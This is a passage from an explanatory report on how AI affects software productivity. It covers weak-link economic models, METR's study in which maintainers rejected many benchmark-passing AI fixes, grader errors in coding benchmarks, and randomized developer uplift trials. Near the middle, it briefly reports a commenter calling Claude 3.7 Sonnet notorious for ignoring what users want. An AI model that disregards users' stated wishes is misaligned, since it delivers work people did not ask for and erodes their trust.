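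An improvement raises output more the closer it is to the finished product. In the example with θ = 0.5, a 25% improvement one stage before release raises releases by about 10%, while a doubling two stages before release raises them by less than 9%. A tool that helps a little with preparing releases could therefore do more for users than one that helps a lot with writing code. This is hard to see from a benchmark that tests only code writing.

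### O-rings and weak links

The economist Michael Kremer made a similar argument in 1993 with his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer multiplies the quality of each step to get the quality of the finished product, so one bad step spoils the whole. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole process goes right about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step it goes right only about 60% of the time. If an AI performs nine steps perfectly and a hurried person checks the tenth with 80% reliability, the result is 80% reliable. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the idea to individual jobs. For example, employers have little use for a programmer whose code only partly works.

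Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time that automation frees on their remaining tasks. Suppose someone divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the person can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three instead of two hours. The product of the four qualities rises to about 2.4 times its original value. It would still rise if the machine did its task a little less than half as well as the person did.

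Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, forecasts that add up each task's exposure to automation overstate how many workers AI will displace. Workers' income can rise, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. This conclusion about displacement does not imply that estimates of output are too high. In the four-task example, someone who looked only at the automated task would underestimate the gain.

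*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) considers this limit for whole economies, where some tasks are weak links that hold back the rest. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Fully automating tasks that make up a given share of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − share), which is the ceiling in the layered model when σ is 0.5. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Automating half of all tasks, measured by spending, would at most double output, nine tenths would raise it at most tenfold, and 99% at most a hundredfold. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

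### Where the limits give way

The 26% ceiling assumes that the amount of human work at the next stage never changes. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification, since developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on everything else. If there are two stages, θ is 0.5, and one person does both stages and divides the day efficiently, half the day goes to writing code. Once writing code takes no time, the whole day can go to the next stage. That doubles the human work there, and output rises by 152% instead of 26% (2 × 1.26 = 2.52).

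Most workplaces probably lie between these figures. A company whose reviews all go through two senior engineers cannot simply reassign its junior programmers to reviewing. But some evidence suggests that workers shift their effort when they can. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan goods and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments. The experiment rotated cashiers between the usual job and a redesigned one, and the results support the idea that automating one task lets workers put more effort into the other, though a cashier's job is much simpler than reviewing software.

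Amdahl's law already allows for this shift, because it counts every hour saved as available for other work. Its weakness is that it assumes the remaining work stays the same size. In the ten-hour job, if AI cuts execution time to zero but the other work grows from six hours to eight because people have to check code they didn't write, the speed-up falls from 1.67 times to 1.25. If the other work grows to ten hours, there is no gain. A time study from before AI can't show whether the other work will grow.

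The remaining work can also shrink, because easier execution can help people find out what they want. One Useful Thing describes a four-day class in which business students, few of whom had ever written code, used AI to build working prototypes of start-ups. The instructor judged them about ten times further along than earlier classes had got in a whole semester, partly because changing direction had become so easy. There was no control group, and nobody had to maintain the prototypes. Still, building three versions and picking one substitutes execution for specification, which the layered model would represent as a higher σ.

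The size of the task also matters. If a person needs half an hour to check an AI's answer, the AI must succeed more than half the time to be worth using on a one-hour task, but only more than 5% of the time on a ten-hour task if checking takes no longer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a theory in which a firm can let an AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the final output. The amount of checking then does not grow with the number of steps, but each extra step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

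Suppose a person has three one-hour tasks like the earlier example, and instructions and checking take 30 minutes in total, whether they cover one task or all three. If the AI is 80% reliable on each task, the person works 1.43 times as fast as without AI by checking each task separately, and 1.53 times as fast by checking only at the end. At 95%, the figures are 1.82 and 3.23. Checking each task separately is faster at 70%, and remains so up to about 74%. Above that, a firm does better to check only at the end, and each improvement in the AI then brings a larger gain. If gains arrive this way, small productivity effects today are weak evidence about the effects of a somewhat better AI.

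Some data fit the theory. The researchers who proposed it combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with the order of steps in business processes, and found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. Where the steps AI can do are scattered among ones it can't, people use AI for fewer of them. But the theory may be too optimistic about checking. A reviewer who looks only at a finished report can miss a mistake in how the AI selected the data. GDPval's graders also preferred AI work less often on longer tasks. Long tasks spread the effort of checking over more work, but the AI fails more of them and its errors may be harder to find.

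These ceilings disappear if AI takes over the last human stage. In the layered model, output is limited only because some stage still takes human time. If the ten-hour job's six remaining hours shrink to one, the job speeds up tenfold, and if they shrink to six minutes, a hundredfold. Demirer and colleagues observe that each generation of coding tools has handled more of the production process, from lines of code to whole pull requests, and expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if that continues.

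Economists who accept the arithmetic can still disagree widely about growth, because they disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate from past US data that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The gain from handing a task to a machine therefore grows a little every year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites projections from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth becomes detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then, mainly because its author thinks AI will take over the remaining tasks much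 sooner than Jones allows for.

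## Would work that passes a benchmark's tests be accepted?

A benchmark score can predict how often delegated work will succeed only if the benchmark's tests pass the same work that the recipient would accept. In open-source software, the recipient is a maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated grader, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

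### The maintainer study

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The fixes came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The researchers uploaded each fix as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the human fix. Maintainers reviewed the pull request on GitHub much as they normally would. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to mergeable. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written it. They saw the same issue several times with different fixes, but a check found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

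Maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Adding up the counts for each model gives 265 that had passed the automated grader, and the other 31 appear to be the failing fixes that maintainers checked separately. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so the study also measured how often they reject good work. It mixed the AI's pull requests with 47 that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these 47. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details.

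METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and maintainers accept 25 of its fixes. The gap before adjustment is 35 percentage points. Maintainers would have accepted only 68 of 100 human fixes, so the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 25/0.68, or 37%. The human fixes all pass the tests, so the 60% pass rate needs no adjustment, and the gap falls to 23 points. The actual average gap is 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

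The 24.2-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, but that doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human fixes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised human fixes that their own project had merged. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the gap is somewhat overstated.

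The study also converted its results into time horizons:

| Model | Fixes that passed the tests (95 problems) | 50% horizon, automated grader | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

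METR describes this as roughly a sevenfold overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and the curves have to extrapolate beyond it. The figures also seem to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, a model would need about three quarters of the human acceptance rate to count as succeeding half the time, which makes the gap look larger.

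### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups: the fix did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Functional errors mean that the benchmark overstated the AI's capability, whereas poor quality means only that it overstated the AI's usefulness. Maintainers rejected code for both reasons, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors.

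The mix of failures differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing fixes to be functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though many of them had only quality problems where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, which explains why its time horizon based on maintainers' decisions was a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's even though it passed almost as many tests.

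### Does the gap widen over time?

Even a sevenfold gap in time horizons would delay a forecast by only about ten months at the recent pace, if the gap stayed constant. The Decoder reports a similar view from Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers. The gap matters much more if it grows as scores rise.

METR's trend lines give weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the grader's pass rate. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

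The widening also disappears in some of the study's own checks. With GPT-5 excluded, leaving only models that were the best available when they came out, the gap widens by 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The estimated gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn. For time horizons, the estimates were too noisy to support any conclusion about the trend. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

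Even if the gap in points widened, the AI's passing work need not have become less acceptable. The pass rate roughly doubled over the period, from about 32% to 66%, so the gap would have grown by more than ten points a year even if maintainers had accepted the same share of passing fixes throughout. The data therefore fit a constant proportional gap of a little over 40% about as well as a growing one.

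Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. The post compares ways of predicting each model's acceptance rate from the other models' rates. Assuming a constant rate gave a mean squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a rising line, which means typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With five models, that difference is hardly enough to tell which assumption is better. The acceptance rate also doesn't capture some progress, such as Claude Opus 4's move from fixes that failed the tests to fixes that worked but needed tidying.

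### How much work a rejected fix still needs

A rejected fix may need five minutes' work or a complete rewrite. The best evidence on how much work is needed comes from METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study with harder tasks. It used 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib (a JavaScript library) and Hypothesis (a Python testing tool). Both projects were also in the 2025 trial that found AI slowed experienced developers down. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

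Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. This is roughly the rate expected from its time horizon of about an hour, so the tasks were not unusually hard under automated grading. METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a functional error that the human-written tests missed.

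One of the issues was a request for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that computers store in several parts. The AI's version passed all 26 test cases, and the reviewer judged its core code functionally identical to the human-written one. But the AI rewrote something the project already had, added unnecessary checks, and wrote inadequate tests and documentation. The estimated time to fix these problems was 15 minutes.

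METR estimated that the four passing runs needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks. The average for all 15 runs was 42 minutes. An unmergeable fix can therefore still save time. If repairing it takes 42 minutes and doing the task by hand takes 78, the person saves time as long as instructions, waiting and review take less than 36 minutes in total. These estimates are rough because the staff made them by comparing the AI's work with the human fix, without repairing the code.

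In the LessWrong discussion of the *METR Research Update*, one commenter called Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want. That may explain why the update's result was so bad, but the March 2026 study also found a gap for later models.

### Objections to the comparison

METR itself raises most of the objections. The AI had one attempt and saw no reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that AI is incapable of passing review, or that the comparison with people is on equal terms. An AI that could answer comments would surely get more of its work accepted, but somebody would have to write those comments, and the benchmark leaves out that work too.

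Better instructions might also fix much of the problem. METR thinks this is likely for code quality and project standards, which is plausible because a project can write down its conventions once and give them to the AI every time. The 2025 study gives a little evidence that the improvement may be limited. METR instructed the AI to run any formatting checks the project had, but three of the four passing runs still had formatting or similar faults. However, METR spent only a few hours on the instructions and used a basic scaffold.

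The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that a project normally runs on every pull request, because these no longer ran on the old copies of the code. They knew only that the fixes had passed a grader built from tests. This could have made them more cautious, or let them miss faults that the checks would have caught. METR also departed from normal practice by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. This clearly helped the AI, because inadequate tests were the one fault that all four passing runs shared in the 2025 study. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the AI-written code even though its authorship was hidden, since such code often has a distinctive style.

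Maintainers' standards may change as AI writes and reviews more of the code. In 2025, METR considered whether documentation and tidy formatting might matter less to AI systems, which have better short-term memory than people. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and tidy formatting become more useful as a project grows.

### Errors in the graders

METR counted every failed test as a rejection, which assumes that SWE-bench Verified's tests almost never fail good work. The maintainers in its study looked at the 31 failing fixes, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. However, that sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit of problems that its o3 model often failed, published a month earlier, suggests that the tests can often reject valid fixes. In 35.5% of those problems, the tests required a particular implementation,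 and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.

One problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, requires diagrams that show the types a programmer has declared. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in SymPy. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

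These errors could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose a model wrote a good fix for each of the benchmark's roughly 82 faulty problems, the tests rejected all of these fixes, and maintainers accepted them at the same adjusted rate as the passing ones. Acceptance would rise by about nine points, which would shrink the gap from 24 points to 15. The true correction must be smaller, because models passed some of the faulty problems.

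Tests can also pass bad work. Besides the wrong fixes that Wang and colleagues found among passing answers on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. Human reviewers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for an AI-assisted review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a bug. In the software project Flipt, an operator meant to check that a value is not on a list checked that it was on the list. The project later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an AI that implements the operator correctly fails.

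Datacurve, which built a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often such errors change the verdict. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company found that SWE-Bench Pro's grader was wrong on about a third of the attempts the company reviewed. Failing good work was the more common error, at about 24% compared with 8.5% for passing bad work. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and it relied on a language model to decide which solutions were correct. That model found almost no errors in Datacurve's own grader.

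The same faults occur in scientific benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to check whether each task's instructions, model solution and grader agreed. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but its grader searches the list for drug names. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task become attached to their own solution and forget which of their choices they never stated. Several rounds of expert review had missed these defects. An AI audit of 50 tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15, so such errors should become easier to remove. Removing them would still leave the maintainers' objections to style and structure, which SWE-bench's tests are not designed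 to measure.

### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer study with models released that year. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks that grade solutions against maintainers' requirements. One is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues launched for the AI company Cognition in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to write down what would make a change mergeable. The grader combines tests, limits on which files a change may modify, and a language model that assesses code quality. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, and the others earn credit for each criterion they meet.

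One task asks for a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical today, but the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made printing all warnings through the function an essential requirement, so the solution scored zero, though it would have passed ordinary tests of the program's output.

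In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By late October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1. These scores are not strictly comparable with June's because version 1.1 gives no credit to runs that looked up solutions online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. On the harder version 2.0, where the human solutions change 89% more lines on average, the same two models scored 45.5% and 42.8%. The share of solutions that met every essential requirement is at least as high as the score, because a passing solution can still lose marks. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

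*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks from 87 projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical human solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

These scores suggest that the best models of late 2026 can often meet standards closer to a maintainer's on fairly large changes, though far from reliably. They cannot be used to estimate the size of the gap that METR measured. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also has no human baseline. Its reference solutions get full marks by design, whereas maintainers who did not know who had written the code rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects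 had merged.

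## Do people finish work faster with AI in controlled trials?

Researchers time people working with and without AI to find out whether it saves time, since a maintainer's verdict on a fix doesn't show this. They assign the AI at random so that better programmers or easier tasks don't end up mostly in one group. The result is an estimate of uplift, which is how much faster people work, or how much more they produce, with AI than without it.

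### Early trials on set tasks

The first trials found large gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 56% less time. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists a trial with 96 Google engineers in which three AI features together cut the time spent on a more complicated task by 21%.

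In both trials the researchers had already decided what to build, and everyone built the same thing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the HTTP server also came with automatic tests the programmers could see. The AI's training data probably included many similar servers. So the HTTP server trial was much like a task benchmark with a person added. It fairly tested whether AI speeds up writing code, but it left out most of the specification and integration work and made verification nearly effortless.

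Field trials let people do their own work but measure it less precisely. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and by more for less experienced developers. The researchers counted pull requests, so a developer who started splitting each change into two would double the count without doing any more work.

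*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a few less favourable controlled experiments, which found no significant difference or found that people spent considerable time verifying the AI's output. Most of the early trials used models weaker than GPT-4, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, most of them two hours of work or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue, with equal probability, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

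When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool as much or as little as they liked. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work as a pull request, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and reported their total time before and after review. The reported time therefore included the work needed to meet the project's usual standard, which the automated graders in the last section don't check. It did not include the reviewers' time or discussions about what the project should do.

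The developers completed 246 tasks. With AI allowed, they took 19% longer.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they expected to need 76 minutes with AI and later thought they had needed about 80, but they actually needed 119. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the economists predicted time savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

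The 19% comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. The estimated change in time is e^β − 1. Correcting for the forecast matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the tasks without AI. Comparing average times without this correction gives a slowdown of 34%.

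### Where the time went

Most developers recorded their screens. METR staff labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds, removed faulty recordings and used the remaining 74, which covered 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle slightly more often.

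When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting. On the 119-minute task, that comes to roughly 15 minutes, which is less than the 19 minutes lost. Any coding time the AI saved would leave even more lost time to explain, so prompting and abandoned attempts presumably took a good deal of time too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve an issue, then threw everything away and did it by hand. In the formula for delegating a task, this developer spent time on the instructions and the checking, and then on the whole job as well.

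The code that developers accepted also needed work. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

Much of the trouble came from things that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the maintainers knew which data would pass through a piece of code, so they knew to keep a particular line to handle an odd older case. The AI had no way of knowing this, and the developer found this kind of knowledge very hard to put in a prompt. Experts who write the code themselves spend almost no effort on such specification because they never have to state what they know, but it takes effort when somebody else writes the code.

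The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers rated themselves expert in and smaller on unfamiliar ones, which fits this explanation. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. But METR had too few tasks to establish these differences firmly.

### Could the slowdown be an artefact?

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so those who judged its usefulness correctly and cared only about speed should never have been slower with it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism kept developers using the AI. The developers may also have been trading speed for ease. Some said the work felt less effortful with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If they were making that trade, the slowdown is real, but they got easier work in return, which completion times don't measure.

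The researchers checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and its lack of access to unwritten context. They found evidence against six, including cheating and the way they measured time. Developers used AI against the rules in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when timed from the recordings and 24% when timed from self-reports. About an eighth of the pull requests had not been reviewed by the end of the study, but even extreme assumptions about how long their revisions would take gave a slowdown of 14% to 23%.

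Developers may have done more within each task when they had AI, which is harder to rule out. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. This counts against the explanation, but it relies on their own reports.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes no effect. The trial also covered only 16 developers, working on mature projects with AI that is now very old. Becker and colleagues said that the result was compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up much more robust than the slowdown. That seems right, because even if the trial had found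 no slowdown, the developers' estimates would still have been off by 20 points.

### The follow-up in late 2025

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, partly to see what newer tools had changed. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories (separate bodies of code) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial, and the rest came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

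| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, late 2025 (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| New developers, late 2025 (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speed-up. The evidence for a change since the original trial is stronger. If the two estimates are independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is a little over two standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. However, the ten people who came back may differ from the six who did not.

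The new developers gained almost nothing from AI, even though some of them worked on small, young projects, where the original trial gave reasons to expect bigger gains. Either that expectation was wrong or the new trial left out the work on which AI helped most.

### Who and what dropped out

METR believes its trial missed some of the work that AI speeds up most. By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves, and some declined to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the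 pay from $150 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Random assignment still gives an accurate answer for the eight tasks in the trial.

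For this reason METR regards its figures as a probable lower bound. The tasks that developers held back, because they expected AI to help most with them, probably did have larger gains than the rest, though smaller than the developers imagined. In the original trial, developers' forecasts were wrong about the general level of savings but roughly right about which tasks suited AI. Developers were not slowed down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

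*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), estimates how much missing developers and tasks biased the results. In METR's published data, AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, by 12% where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% otherwise. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that leans towards large gains. However, the estimate can't exceed the effects in the data, so even 20% is too low if AI would have cut many of the missing tasks from 20 hours to two.

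### Timing people who run several agents

The later trial also had trouble measuring how long tasks took. An AI agent can work on a task by itself for many minutes, and developers increasingly used that time to do other things. Some told METR they no longer knew how to report the time a task had taken.

Trials that assign AI task by task assume that people do one task at a time, which was becoming less true of the heaviest users of AI. For example, a developer might start an agent on each of two tasks that would take an hour each by hand, switch between them, and finish both in an hour. If the developer reports the time from start to finish, each task took an hour and AI appears to have saved no time, even though the developer did two hours' work in one. If the developer reports only the time spent attending to each task, each took half an hour, which is accurate as long as they remember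 how they divided the hour.

As remedies, METR has considered running shorter, better-paid trials, which more people might agree to complete, or assigning AI to whole developers instead of single tasks. The second option would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise because developers differ so much. METR has also examined 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put an upper limit on the gain without a trial. Company records of output cover many more people, but they can't show what the same people would have done without AI.

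### One research task, two AI models

Another remedy is to go back to giving everyone the same task, and METR tried a version of this in November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

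This design avoids most of the problems in the previous trial. Participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI, because there is only one task. Nobody has to go a day without AI, so its keenest users have less reason to decline to take part. Counting only active human work also removes the question of how to count the time when an agent runs alone.

Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the gain from a better model and not the gain from AI. That second gain depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, Fable 5 might do little more than make up the loss.

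As in the early trials, participants had a clear goal and could easily check whether they had met it, so the ratio may be smaller for vaguer work. METR published the pilot as a research note on a method it was trying out, and because the pilot used a single task, it can't show how the ratio varies across kinds of work.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Because trials have become so hard to run, METR has also returned to surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

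The two answers can both be correct, because AI changes what people choose to do. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates three measures of uplift: on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in value. Suppose someone's ordinary work, which used to fill a 40-hour week, takes 32 hours with AI. They spend the other eight hours building interactive dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand and that nobody would have bothered to make before. The uplift on the old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25 times. The tasks they do now would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the uplift on those is 3 times. If the team values the dashboards as much as 16 hours of ordinary work, the value of the week has risen from 40 to 56 hours of ordinary work, or 1.4 times.

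Surveys that ask "how much faster are you?" probably get something close to the threefold figure. METR suspects this happens in Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, which some forecasters use to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Asking about value is a better guide to that speedup, but people find the question harder to answer. METR asked three versions of its question partly to check them against one another, and two that should have produced roughly equivalent answers differed noticeably.

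The early-2025 trial largely avoided this complication because the developers listed their tasks before random assignment. It comes closest to measuring the uplift on old tasks. The late-2025 trial is less clear, since some developers told METR that they were choosing tasks to suit their agents.

### How far to trust what people report

The strongest reason to doubt self-reported speed-ups is the early-2025 trial, in which participants' estimates of their own speed-up were about 40 percentage points above the measured result. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and similarly found that positive effects were more common in studies that relied on people's perceptions than in those that used objective measures or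 statistical tests. They could not calculate an average effect because the studies measured productivity and related outcomes in 187 different ways.

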